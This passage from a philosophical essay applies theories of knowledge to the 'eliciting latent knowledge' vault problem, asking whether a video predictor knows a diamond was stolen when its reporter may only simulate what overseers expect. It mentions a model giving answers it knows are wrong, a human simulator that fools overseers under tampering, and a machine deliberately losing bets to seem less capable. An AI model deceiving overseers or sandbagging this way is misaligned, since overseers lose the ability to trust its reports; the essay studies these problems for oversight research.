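This definition is contextualist because "we" refers to the people talking about S. S's evidence eliminates a possibility if S would have had different experiences or memories in it. DeRose's memory of the bank does not eliminate the possibility that it has since changed its hours, because he would remember the same thing if it had. When little is at stake, he can properly ignore that possibility. After his wife mentions it, he is no longer ignoring it, so he can't be properly ignoring it. Lewis suspected that philosophers destroy knowledge in the same way, by thinking about possibilities of error that people ignore in daily life.

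Lewis didn't think that justification was what turned true belief into knowledge. People can know a chick's sex from subtle visual cues without knowing what the cues are, so he thought knowledge was possible without justification. And someone who justifiably and truly believes that their lottery ticket will lose still doesn't know it, however many tickets there are. High credence is therefore not enough for knowledge on his view, which matters for a machine that outputs probabilities.

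Some possibilities can never be properly ignored, whatever the context. One is the possibility that actually obtains, so nobody knows anything false. Interest-relative and relativist accounts normally make truth a condition of knowledge too. A correspondence theorist can therefore accept contextualism, an interest-relative account or relativism. They can say that a belief must always match the world, while how secure the match must be for "knows" to apply varies.

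### "I knew he was dead"

None of this explains the commenter's example from the first section, "I knew he was dead, until he showed up on my doorstep." A lower standard for knowledge might allow weaker evidence, but the man was still alive. The example needs another explanation, unless Hazlett is right that the verb "know" doesn't require truth.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, discuss a similar claim, that everyone knew stress caused ulcers before two Australian doctors proved that bacteria cause them. They think people accept this claim because they imagine how things seemed to those who believed stress was the cause. Philosophers call this protagonist projection. In an earlier study, Machery and others found a way to filter it out. Participants in four countries read about people in Gettier cases, whose beliefs are true by luck. Some said that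 the person "knows". But when the choice was between "really knew" and "didn't really know but only thought she knew", the great majority chose the second.

That study concerned true beliefs, so it doesn't directly show what people mean when they say they "knew" something false. Still, the man at the door would presumably agree that his friend had only thought he was dead. If the overseers later say "We knew the diamond was there, until we opened the vault," we can likewise take them to mean that they only thought it was there.

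### What a knower can rely on

Interest-relative accounts start from the idea that if you know something, it seems you can rely on it in deciding what to do. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint similarly requires a machine's knowledge to be ready for action. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, gives the example of cooking for friends, where you start from what you know about the ingredients and what your friends like. If knowing required certainty, you could not start. But if it required some fixed, lower level of certainty, your evidence that a friend isn't allergic to peanuts might barely meet that level, and you still shouldn't rely on that evidence when a mistake could kill them. Weatherson concludes that the level required for knowledge varies with how important it is to be right and how hard it would be to find out more. An ancient precedent is Philo of Larissa, a sceptical head of Plato's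 Academy, who thought that the evidence people need before acting on an impression depends on the stakes, though he probably did not extend this to knowledge.

The vault allows a version with numbers. Suppose that on an ordinary day the diamond is safe, and the predictor's credence that it is safe is 0.99. The overseers adopt this credence. They can pay 1 unit for an inspection that would reveal any theft in time to prevent the loss. If they skip it, they run a 0.01 chance of missing a theft. If a missed theft costs 10 units, skipping the inspection has an expected cost of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units, so skipping is better. If a missed theft costs 1,000 units, the expected cost is 10 units, and they should inspect. In general, with credence *c*, inspection cost *I* and loss *L*, skipping is better when

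(1 − *c*) × *L* < *I*, or equivalently *c* > 1 − *I*/*L*.

The overseers need a credence above 0.9 to skip the inspection in the first case and above 0.999 in the second. With a credence of 0.99, they break even when the loss is 100 units.

So far this is only about what to do. A conclusion about knowledge also requires the principle that people may rely on what they know. If the overseers knew that the diamond was safe, they could reason that an inspection would be a waste of money. They can't reason this way with 1,000 units at stake, so on an interest-relative account they don't know that the diamond is safe, even though it is. With 10 units at stake they may know. Lewis's lottery example suggests that passing the threshold may not be enough, since the probability that a ticket in a lottery of 10,000 will lose would pass either threshold, yet we don't seem to know that it will lose.

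Most interest-relative theorists emphasise high stakes, but in the formula only the ratio of *I* to *L* matters. Weatherson likewise thinks that long odds, not high stakes, remove knowledge. The overseers should pay 0.05 units to inspect the diamond even if they could lose only 10, but they should not pay 50 units even if they could lose 1,000.

Weatherson's main example involves a small sum of money. Anisa has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. The next day she plays a game in which she picks one of two sentences and says whether it is true, winning $50 if she is right. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four" and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415." She picks blue, says it is true, and wins. Weatherson thinks her choice was irrational because she took a needless risk. But if she knew the date, she knew that picking blue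 would win the $50, just as picking red would.

Each of the four possible responses has an awkward consequence. Perhaps Anisa never knew the date, in which case people learn very little from good books. Perhaps picking blue was rational. Perhaps, as Weatherson thinks, she knew the date the night before and lost that knowledge when the game began. Or perhaps she still knew it, and it was irrational to do something she knew would get the best result. Weatherson suspects that most philosophers who discuss such cases prefer this last answer.

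Their answer is less odd than Weatherson makes it sound. Jessica Brown, objecting to interest-relative accounts, pointed out that people often check things they know, and Weatherson accepts that this can be sensible. An inspector may know that a restaurant is clean because he was there a few days ago, and still have good reason to make a random check. Someone who wants to check a good kitchen scale has to use another one, even a slightly worse one, because weighing the same beans on the same scale again would not show that it was faulty. For the same reason, the overseers could not check the predictor just by asking it whether it was working. So even though the overseers should inspect the diamond, they may still know it is safe. To show that they don't know, Weatherson has to argue that they should inspect it *because* they might be wrong. That is true in the example with 1,000 units, but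 defenders of a fixed standard can reply that knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error.

### Do ordinary judgements follow the stakes?

DeRose has said that the best grounds for contextualism come from how people use "know" outside philosophy. Experiments can test how people use the word, and until recently most of the results counted against his view.

Rose and colleagues gave bank cases to 4,504 people at nineteen sites in sixteen countries. In both the low-stakes and the high-stakes story, Bob says that he knows the bank will be open on Saturday. This avoids a flaw in DeRose's original pair, where readers might agree that a character lacks knowledge only because he says so himself. The researchers analysed answers only from the roughly 78 per cent of participants who correctly answered a question about whether it was important to deposit the money.

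When they asked whether Bob's statement was true, the stakes made a statistically significant difference only in Spain, the UK and Japan, where it was small. They also asked participants to choose between "Bob knows" and "Bob thinks he knows … but he doesn't actually know". Overall, 63 per cent said he knew in the low-stakes story and 58 per cent in the high-stakes one. With so many participants, that difference was statistically significant, so the study did find an effect, but it was far smaller than the switch from knowledge to ignorance that DeRose and Stanley expected.

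In another design, participants say how much evidence someone needs in order to know something. Ángel Pinillos described a student, Peter, checking a paper for typos, and asked how many times he has to proofread it before he knows there are none. The median answer was two when little depended on the paper and five when a lot did. However, Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found that the effect persisted when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". People may simply think Peter has to be more careful when more is at stake. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025), Porter and colleagues used both designs with 17 populations in 11 countries. The stakes had an effect only when participants said how much evidence was needed. Porter and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs about when to attribute knowledge differ from how they attribute it in practice.

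Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, replied to the negative results with a new design. Participants imagined saying that they knew the bank would be open, and then getting a phone call from their partner about household chores, a very important bill, or evidence that the bank might be closed. They then said whether they stood by their claim. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated the experiment with 100 people in each condition. He added one version in which participants had said that a colleague, Peter, knew the bank would be open, and another in which they first chose whether to claim knowledge. The table shows how many did not stand by the claim.

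| Study and story | Chores | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou, bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Dinges and Zakkou, typing errors | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |
| Shurakov, own knowledge | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, Peter's knowledge | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, own knowledge, after choosing to claim it | 6% | 43% | 95% |

These effects are large, and Shurakov's replication makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke. The figures for Peter are hard to explain on interest-relative accounts, because the bill belongs to the participant and nothing has changed for Peter. Defenders can say that people project their own worries onto Peter, but Dinges and Zakkou found that thinking of more ways to be wrong explained only part of the effect.

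It is less clear that participants changed their minds about whether they knew. As Shurakov admits, someone may decline to stand by a claim without taking it back. A person who hears that a mistake would be disastrous might just become more careful about what they vouch for. The results also don't favour contextualism over relativism, because nobody asked participants whether their earlier claim had been true when they made it.

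Jackson suggests in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?* that people's judgements depend on their psychological distance from a scenario, so a fictional character's stakes hardly affect them. This would fit both sets of experiments, since Bob's stakes were not the participants' own, while participants in the phone-call experiments imagined that the bill was theirs. If Jackson is right, the judge's stakes matter most, as contextualists and relativists would expect. But this might still be a fact about psychology and not about what "knows" means.

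### Shifts that speakers do not notice

If the standard for "knows" changes with context, people seem surprisingly unaware of it. When someone in Leeds says "It's raining here" and someone in Madrid says "It isn't raining here," neither thinks the other is mistaken. But a person who claims to know that the bank will be open, and then denies knowing it after hearing about the bill, usually thinks they are withdrawing the first claim, even though the two statements don't conflict according to contextualism. Greenough and Kindermann report in *The Semantic Error Problem for Epistemic Contextualism* that some philosophers would call this problem fatal.

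Contextualists reply that the standards for applying other words also change without our noticing. Lewis gives the example of "flat", which he borrowed from Peter Unger. People call a road flat while ignoring its small bumps, and if somebody points the bumps out, they may concede that it wasn't flat after all. DeRose adds that every theory has to attribute some error to speakers. If the standard for knowing never changed, he would be wrong in one of the two bank cases, and so would everyone who agreed with him in both. He can also explain why nobody says "I knew earlier, but now that the stakes are high I don't." Once the standard is high, it applies to "knew" as well.

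These replies show that the error is possible and perhaps not very strange, but they don't fully explain why people feel that they are taking something back. Relativists explain this more simply by saying that the earlier claim is false as assessed from the new context. But they must then accept that whether a claim is true can depend on who assesses it, and when. Shurakov cites experiments by Markus Kneer in which ordinary speakers' retractions fitted contextualism better than MacFarlane's relativism, though the experiments concerned words like "tasty" rather than "knows".

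A further objection relies on knowledge being factive, meaning that only truths can be known. Suppose a contextualist in a very strict context says that, in ordinary contexts, people can truly say "Keith knows that he has hands." This implies that Keith has hands. So a contextualist who knows the theory can work out that Keith has hands, but by the strict standard nobody knows that. Montminy and Skolits, in *Defending the Coherence of Contextualism*, answer that contextualists need not be asserting that their theory is true, and that explaining contextualism doesn't itself raise the standard. Their second point seems right about a seminar, but it helps less when overseers have a great deal at stake. They can't say that the predictor knows "by its own lower standard" that the diamond is gone unless they are prepared to agree that it is gone.

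### Good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asked why people have a concept of knowledge. He imagined a simple society whose members depend on each other for information, and proposed that the concept exists to pick out good informants. At first, someone who wants to know whether *p* looks for a person who is likely to be right, willing to say so, and recognisable as reliable. But people also pass information on to others, who may have more to lose if it is wrong. Craig thought the concept would therefore come to cover only informants good enough for people with many different purposes.

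The idea that "knows" serves to recommend informants could support either a varying standard for knowledge or a fixed one. If the word recommends an informant to a particular inquirer, the standard should depend on what that inquirer needs. If it recommends an informant to everybody, the standard should be stable and perhaps quite high. Rysiew (2020) reports in *Notes to Epistemic Contextualism* that philosophers dispute how high that standard would have to be, and whether picking out informants is the only or main function of the concept of knowledge.

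Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information. A man who comes in dripping wet is a source of information about the weather even if he says nothing, and an informant if he tells you that it is raining. Without a reporter, the predictor is only a source. A direct translator could make it an informant, while a human simulator would only sound like one. Since the overseers can't tell from training which of the two they have, they may have a good informant that they can't recognise. That might not be enough for knowledge in Craig's simple society, but under the later, more demanding concept, the predictor could know even though these particular overseers have no way to tell.

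The stakes may also affect how much evidence the overseers need before they can learn from the reporter. Croce and Poenicke argue in *Testing What's at Stake* that practical interests raise or lower the requirements for trusting a speaker, and so for gaining knowledge from what they say. If so, a few successful tests of the reporter might let the overseers learn from it about a paperweight but not about a diamond.

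### What the predictor knows

On contextualism, someone speaks truly in saying that the predictor knows that *p* and its overseers do not if

1. *p* is true,
2. the predictor believes that *p*, or has an internal state that does the work of a belief,
3. the predictor's evidence or reliability meets the standard that the speaker's context sets, and
4. the overseers do not believe that *p*, or their evidence or reliability falls short of that standard.

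According to relativism, the context of whoever assesses the statement sets the standard. On an interest-relative account, there are two standards, one set by the predictor's interests and one by the overseers'. A model that only forecasts video has little or nothing to lose if the diamond is gone. Oddly, then, the model and the overseers could hold the same true belief on the same evidence, yet only the model would have knowledge, because the overseers have more at stake.

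In the swapped-diamond case, the overseers do not know in any context that the diamond is still there, because the swap actually happened, so nobody can properly ignore it.

Whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone depends on the context. Assume that it has a sound link to the fact and a credence of 0.98. In its own context, where the only task is to forecast what the camera will show, that should be enough for knowledge. In the overseers' context, it depends on what they would do with the information. Suppose they could inspect the stone for 1 unit before raising an alarm. If a false alarm cost 10 units, the expected cost of not inspecting first would be 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units, less than the cost of inspecting, so they could rely on the predictor. If a false alarm meant closing the city's roads at a cost of 1,000 units, the expected cost would be 20 units, and they could truly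 say that the predictor did not know. They would probably say this whatever the stakes, because they think the diamond is there, but that would be a bad reason.

A later reader of the incident report, with nothing at stake, can truly say that the predictor knew. According to contextualism, the overseers' strict denial was also true. A relativist who shares the reader's relaxed standard would call the denial false. On an interest-relative account, the reader's situation doesn't affect whether the predictor knew. A reader deciding whether to install the same predictor in another vault might have to apply a stricter standard and, according to contextualism or relativism, could then no longer truly say that it knew.

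The unknown-physics case is similar, except that nobody can inspect the stone. The overseers still don't know that the diamond is there. But since every instrument contradicts the predictor, they have reason to take seriously the possibility that it has gone wrong, and in that context its evidence may not be good enough for knowledge. A reader who has since learned the physics could properly ignore that possibility and say that the predictor knew all along. Weatherson thinks that people need less certainty when it is harder to find out more, so on his version the predictor might know more easily here than in the swapped-diamond case. That makes some sense if knowledge is what one can reasonably start from, but the difficulty of checking a machine seems a poor reason to credit it with knowledge.

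Raising or lowering the standard for knowledge doesn't help in the no-counterpart case, because the doubt is about whether the predictor has any belief about the diamond. A contextualist could say that "believes" also depends on context. For an insurer deciding whether to pay, the predictor's state might be close enough to the belief that the diamond is gone, while a scientist studying the predictor might need a more exact translation. This would be an additional theory, which the bank cases don't support.

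## Whether a match between a machine's internal state and the world can be defined

Every account except the actual-community account has so far relied on the assumption that the predictor has an internal state that functions as a belief. The correspondence account also requires that state to depend on the fact in the right way. We take most of this for granted with people, and can usually ask them what they believe, but for a machine someone has to specify which physical states carry knowledge of which facts.

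In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of short essays, Flint (2021) imagined a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asked what it means, in terms of physics, to claim that knowledge is building up in one region of it. He wanted a definition that did not assume the idea of an agent or a computer, because he hoped to recognise knowledge in systems that nobody had designed by hand. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might learn far more about the people in a house than they expected. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

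### Resemblance and information

The simplest idea is that a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings. When a ship's crew chart a coast, the line on the paper gradually takes on the shape of the shore. But the chart is just as good when stored in a computer, even though nothing in the memory chips looks like a coastline.

Perhaps the match should be between causes rather than appearances. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski gives the example of a computer model of a hurricane. If you change the air pressure at one point in the model, the effects spread through it much as they would through the real storm. Demski believed for a long time that this was the right way to understand correspondence. But people and computers also reason backwards, from effects to causes. For example, a program might use today's readings to work out yesterday's weather. Yesterday's weather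 caused today's readings, but inside the computer the record of today's readings causes the estimate of yesterday's weather, so the causal match fails even if the estimate is correct.

Flint next tried mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing by observing another. For two quantities X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

where p(x, y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum runs over every pair of values. The unit is the bit, which is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

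Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in place or gone, and a warning light gives the right signal 90 per cent of the time. The probabilities are then:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond gone | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Diamond in place | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each row and each column adds up to 0.5, so if the light had nothing to do with the diamond, every cell would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mutual information is

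2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

That is a little over half of what you would learn by inspecting the pedestal. A video that shows the diamond whether or not it is there provides 0 bits.

By this definition, knowledge builds up in a region when the region's mutual information with the rest of the system increases. But the measure doesn't distinguish being right from being wrong. If an electrician wired the light backwards, so that it gave the wrong signal 90 per cent of the time, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits. We can't call the backwards light wrong unless we know what it is supposed to mean.

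Flint's own counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected off the Earth constantly changes the rock's surface at the subatomic scale. The rock therefore gains an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but it does not seem to know anything about them.

One commenter replied that mutual information is basically the right definition and that the rock does hold this knowledge. Someone who examined its quantum structure for long enough could learn about human affairs and how the rock formed. Someone who could examine it only as an ordinary object would learn roughly what it is made of and where its largest cracks are. On this view, how much a thing knows depends on how much detail we describe it in.

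Flint agreed that the information is there, but he wanted a sense of "knows" that bears on what a machine can do. If his robot vacuum had a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, he might switch it off. He would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even if someone could in principle work out much psychology from them. So he used "knowledge" for information that is also ready to guide action, and admitted that this might stretch the ordinary word.

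The commenter's view is consistent, but it makes knowledge too common to be of much use to the overseers, since even the vault's walls would know about the theft. It also doesn't extend to mathematics. Because 1 + 1 must equal 2, there is no uncertainty for an observation to reduce, and the mutual information is zero. For abstract claims like this, the commenter suggested looking at what a system would answer or bet. Flint objected that a deceptive machine might deliberately lose bets to seem less capable, so he wanted a definition that applied directly to its internal states.

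Flint then tried restricting mutual information to digital systems. The voltages in a computer's circuits vary continuously, but engineers group them into zeros and ones, and the current pattern is enough to predict the next pattern without the exact voltages. Flint calls this grouping a digital abstraction layer. He proposed that knowledge builds up when the patterns in such a layer gain mutual information with the physical details of their surroundings. This seems to exclude the rock. However, a video camera that records everything would then gain more knowledge than a person who forgets most of what they see but works out how things behave and acts on that understanding.

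### Information that guides action

Flint's last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), looked at behaviour instead of information. He described a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, the message is about equally likely to reach the satellite wherever it is. As the computer observes and settles on an estimate, its success depends increasingly on the satellite being in the estimated position. Oddly, gaining knowledge makes the computer *less* able to cope with other ways the world might have been.

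Flint turned this into a test. A system is moved without warning into a different environment, and its performance is compared with how it would have performed had it been there all along. The larger the drop in performance, the more knowledge the system had built up. Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan its way round a right-hand bend. If the bend became a left-hand one at the last moment, the go-kart would do worse because it had already begun to steer right. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself would do equally well either way, so it had no knowledge of the bend. Recording everything on a hard drive wouldn't change that result, so the test avoids the problem with the video camera.

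The test measures how committed a system is, not whether it is right. A computer that had settled on the wrong part of the sky would be just as committed as one that had found the satellite. This is not a serious objection, because a correspondence theorist requires truth as a separate condition.

Flint gave up the definition because of a different case. Suppose a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. Nobody's actions ever depend on the map, so by Flint's definition no knowledge built up on board. Yet a visitor would have seen an accurate map being drawn, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

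Charlie Steiner replied in the comments that we count the map as knowledge because we expect the people around it to be able to read maps. John Wentworth suggested thinking of information as removing a limit on what someone can do. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. With a note identifying the iron, the smith can treat each kind differently. This would also explain why the map counts as knowledge, since the crew could have used it to steer differently along different coasts, even if they never did.

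But someone with good enough instruments could also act on what is in the rock. Another commenter therefore proposed counting only the questions that an observer could answer with limited effort. Flint liked this idea and illustrated it with chemistry. In principle, someone could work out the contents of a chemistry textbook from research papers, the papers from raw data, and the data from the laboratory's materials, but each step takes more work. By this standard, the map counts as knowledge and the rock hardly does. Flint still wanted to know how to measure effort and how to give useful questions more weight than trivial ones.

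This seems to be the best of the suggestions, but it has an awkward result. The overseers might need centuries to work out from the predictor's parameters that the diamond is gone, but only a moment with a direct translator. If knowledge depends on this effort, the predictor could come to know about the theft because someone had built a better tool for reading it.

### Seven signs that a model knew

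Christiano and colleagues needed only to recognise clear cases, so they did not look for a general definition. They wanted to be able to say when a model had given one answer although it knew that another was better. They listed seven features that together strongly suggest this. In the vault, suppose the reporter answers that the diamond is in place when it is actually gone. "Loss" is the standard term for the penalty that training assigns to a model's errors. The features are:

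1. The question is unambiguously about something in the world, here the diamond's location.
2. The two answers are very different.
3. The diamond's location has observable effects, and the overseers roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how the overseers use the relevant words, and would answer correctly when they could find out the truth for themselves, if doing so reduced its loss.
5. The diamond's location matters to the model's task, so the best output depends on it.
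6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the diamond's location, and the model has a lower loss because of that correlation.
7. Because of the same feature, the model's output on this occasion has a much lower loss than it would have had if the diamond had been in place.

The list handles Flint's first few counterexamples well. The marks on the rock and the recordings on the go-kart's hard drive correlate with plenty of facts, but the correlations don't help the rock or the go-kart do anything. The unused map also fails the list's test, but Christiano and colleagues do not claim that all seven features are necessary. They also do not claim that the list is strictly sufficient, since they can imagine a case with every feature in which the model intuitively did not know. They leave the final decision to human judgement, which they call unsatisfying, and do not expect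 a formal definition until someone has solved the problem itself. In the meantime, they think existing proposals for training a reporter fail in cases so clear that the definition doesn't matter.

The seventh feature is hard to apply because the result depends on which alternative we consider. Suppose the thieves in the swapped-diamond case left a perfect fake. If they had never come, the camera would have shown the same picture, and the predictor's forecast would have been just as accurate. If they had come and a guard had stopped them, the camera would have shown a struggle, and the forecast would have been wrong. The diamond stays in place in both alternatives, but only the second leads to the conclusion that the predictor knew. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", but they presumably have something like the guard in mind, since they regard a plain swap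 as a very clear case.

### The falling dominoes

The same choice between alternatives arises for tracking theories. Nozick's sensitivity condition requires that the predictor would not believe *p* if *p* were false. Demski shows that whether the predictor meets this condition depends on how we imagine *p* being false.

In Demski's example, the predictor sees that someone has pushed the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere with the rest, so it plainly knows that the last domino will fall. If someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because its information is about the push. If this is what we mean by *p* being false, the belief is not sensitive and the predictor does not know. This would be a bad result for a theory of what a predictor knows, because we usually predict events from their causes, and much of what anyone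 knows about the future would not count as knowledge either.

One could reply that if the last domino had stayed up, it would have been because nobody pushed the first one, so the predictor would not have expected the last one to fall. But this reasons back from an effect to its causes, which philosophers who work on counterfactuals usually try to avoid.

*ELK Thought Dump* replaces the counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Suppose someone sets up the dominoes 1,000 times and pushes the first one in 500 of the runs. The chain breaks in 5 of those 500. The predictor expects the last domino to fall whenever someone pushes the first.

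- The last domino falls in 495 runs, and the predictor expects this in all of them, or 100 per cent.
- The last domino stays up in 505 runs, and the predictor wrongly expects it to fall in 5 of them, or about 1 per cent.

On this reading, the predictor's expectation tracks the fall very well, and the predictor has the knowledge it seemed to have. Demski argues that a high correlation between a fact and what the reporter says about it is necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter.

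However, the percentages depend on which runs we count, and Demski warns that a correlation in training may not last once the system is in use. The human simulator's correlation, for example, could be perfect in training and drop once tampering fools the overseers. Conditional probability therefore has much the same difficulty as reliabilism does with the generality problem, because someone has to choose the range of cases.

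Demski's more ambitious proposal uses a probability distribution that covers the training process, the ways the outside world might be, and the predictor's computation. To find out what the predictor knows, we would take the record of its computation as evidence and calculate the probability that the diamond is gone. For the no-counterpart case, though, the distribution would already have to include the probability that a world described in the predictor's concepts contains a diamond. Specifying that probability is a large part of the translation problem the proposal was meant to solve. The method could also attribute knowledge to the predictor that it lacks, since someone much better at reasoning might draw conclusions from its computation that it had never reached.

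A more basic problem with relying on correlation is that the rock's marks also correlate with human affairs. Nozick could exclude the rock because he also required belief, and rocks don't believe anything. So the definition of knowledge depends heavily on what makes a physical state a belief.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for language models. They first argue that being trained only to predict the next word does not rule out having beliefs, because what a system is for is different from how it works. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people still developed many true beliefs because those beliefs were useful. Similarly, the predictor's training rewards only correct video, but keeping track of the diamond may be a good way to produce it.

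Their first standard is accuracy. If a state is the model's belief about various claims, it should mostly be right about claims we expect the model to get right. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, but this is harder to test and does less to explain why the model performs well. The second is coherence. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a claim should not change the result. The third is uniformity. The same method of reading the state should work across subjects, for cities as well as numbers.

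Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Testing this in general is harder because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs are also useful to a model whose goal is to deceive people.

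All four standards are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might have nothing that meets them. They also admit that uniformity is included for our benefit. If a model tracked the truth differently for every subject, it would in some sense have beliefs, but we could not easily find or use them.

Accuracy and coherence are not enough to identify truth. To test for accuracy, researchers need claims whose truth is already settled, and those are mostly claims that scientists accept. So a state that tracked scientific consensus could do as well on the test as one that tracked the facts. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also be coherent enough to pass. A test on settled claims therefore can't show whether a machine's state matches the world or what a community agrees on, which is the distinction at issue between the accounts of knowledge. To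 tell the two apart, researchers would need claims on which the community is wrong or undecided.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests putting off the argument about whether machines have minds by using a broader category than belief and desire, which he calls generalised propositional attitudes. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of what an AI system represents and aims at. An entry for a chess program might record that it aims to win and has a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve this.

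Chalmers draws on two kinds of principle from the philosophy of mind to explain what a state represents. Under information principles, what a state represents depends on what causes it, so a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. Under use principles, it depends on what the state does, such as making the system seek out cats or talk about them. He reports that most philosophers think neither kind is enough. Information principles work well for perception but less well for ideas such as democracy, while use principles often leave it unclear exactly what a state represents. In discussing tools that read a network's internal states, he also notes that correlations are easy to find, so it is better to change a state as well and see whether the system's behaviour changes accordingly.

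This largely explains Flint's results. Mutual information is an information principle with no requirement about use, so it includes the rock and the video camera. Effect on action is a use principle, and it excludes the map. A definition that required both would exclude the rock and the camera, but to include the map it would still need something like the crew's ability to use it. Chalmers does not claim to have a complete theory, and he expects the project to take decades.

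His broader category, however, makes it harder to deny that a thermostat has knowledge. A working thermostat represents the temperature correctly and does so by a reliable process. If representing something is enough for belief, the simplest version of reliabilism implies that the thermostat knows the temperature. A correspondence theorist has to either accept this or explain what the predictor has that the thermostat lacks.

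One way to accept it is to distinguish kinds of knowledge. Yildirim and Paul, in *From task structures to world models*, grant language models "instrumental" knowledge, which they define by a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have. The predictor clearly has the ability to forecast video, but whether it also has worldly knowledge of the diamond would depend on how it makes its forecasts. Critics object that "instrumental knowledge" normally means what people and other animals gain by grasping how their actions lead to outcomes. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has it, but a system that has only learned statistical patterns may not. The critics compare language models to maps and abacuses, and say that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. If so, the sunken ship is less of a puzzle, because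 the crew knew the coast and the map was only their record of it, though this reply would not help if the ship had no crew.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single mechanism inside it produces all the answers that fit the rule. A table with a separate entry for each answer would not count, even if it gave the same answers. If one mechanism in the predictor kept track of the diamond through thefts, swaps and repairs, that would be a good reason to credit the predictor with more than a thermostat has.

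### Whether the rival accounts avoid the problem

These failures do not count against truth as correspondence. Either the diamond is on its pedestal or it isn't, and a definition of machine belief would not change that. We still lack an account of what in the predictor would have to match the world, but this doesn't prove that there is no match. Philosophers have not managed to define human knowledge either, and few of them conclude that people know nothing. Timothy Williamson, who thinks that knowing cannot be analyzed into more basic parts, would have expected Flint to fail. But Flint would also have failed if "knowledge" did not refer to any definite physical phenomenon.

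The best repairs to the correspondence account all refer to an observer, which is a more worrying result for it. The map counts as knowledge because people can read it, the rock doesn't because reading it would take too much work, and uniformity matters because we want to find a machine's beliefs. A commenter on Flint's essays concluded that a thing holds knowledge only relative to some way of interpreting it. Flint replied by imagining an object from outer space inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode. He asked whether there was really no objective difference between that object and an ordinary rock.

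There is surely a difference, and a correspondence theorist can accept that it involves possible readers. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on what eats it, but not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, how easily someone could read the predictor's state depends on their abilities and tools, but not on whether they think they have read it correctly.

Most of the rival accounts need a definition just as much. The ideal-consensus account requires the predictor to have a belief about the diamond. Peirce's view that beliefs are the same if they would lead to the same actions has an advantage over Flint's test, because it covers what someone would do as well as what they do. But it is harder to apply to a predictor whose only action is to output video. Contextualist and interest-relative accounts also require a belief. Their supporters might be more willing than others to let the permitted effort,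 or the questions that matter, vary with the situation, but they would still have to say what varies.

Only the actual-community account seems to avoid this problem, since it requires an answer and a standing but no particular internal state. Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgement, but this doesn't support the account, because they use that judgement to detect something they think is already true of the model. Kusch thinks the community's judgement makes it true. The difference matters when the community chooses a reporter. If the overseers adopt the human simulator and agree to trust it, the predictor's official answer is that the diamond is in place. On Kusch's account, the predictor would then know that the diamond was in place, even though its forecasts were accurate only because it had tracked the theft.

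## Whether a match with the world fixes what the machine's states mean

We could call the vault's backwards warning light wrong only if we knew what "on" was supposed to mean. The predictor raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Even if researchers found states in it that work as beliefs, they would need an interpretation that says what each state stands for before they could check whether those beliefs match the world. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the match can't determine which interpretation is right, because a great many interpretations make everything match.

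### Putnam's argument

A correspondence theorist thinks that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false, because the world might not be as the theory describes it. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, tried to show that this idea makes no sense. His argument relies on two theorems of logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out.

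1. Imagine an ideal theory, written in the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". It is consistent, it predicts every observation correctly, and it is as simple and plausible as anyone could wish. Leave open only whether it is true.
2. Suppose that the world contains infinitely many things, and that the theory implies this.
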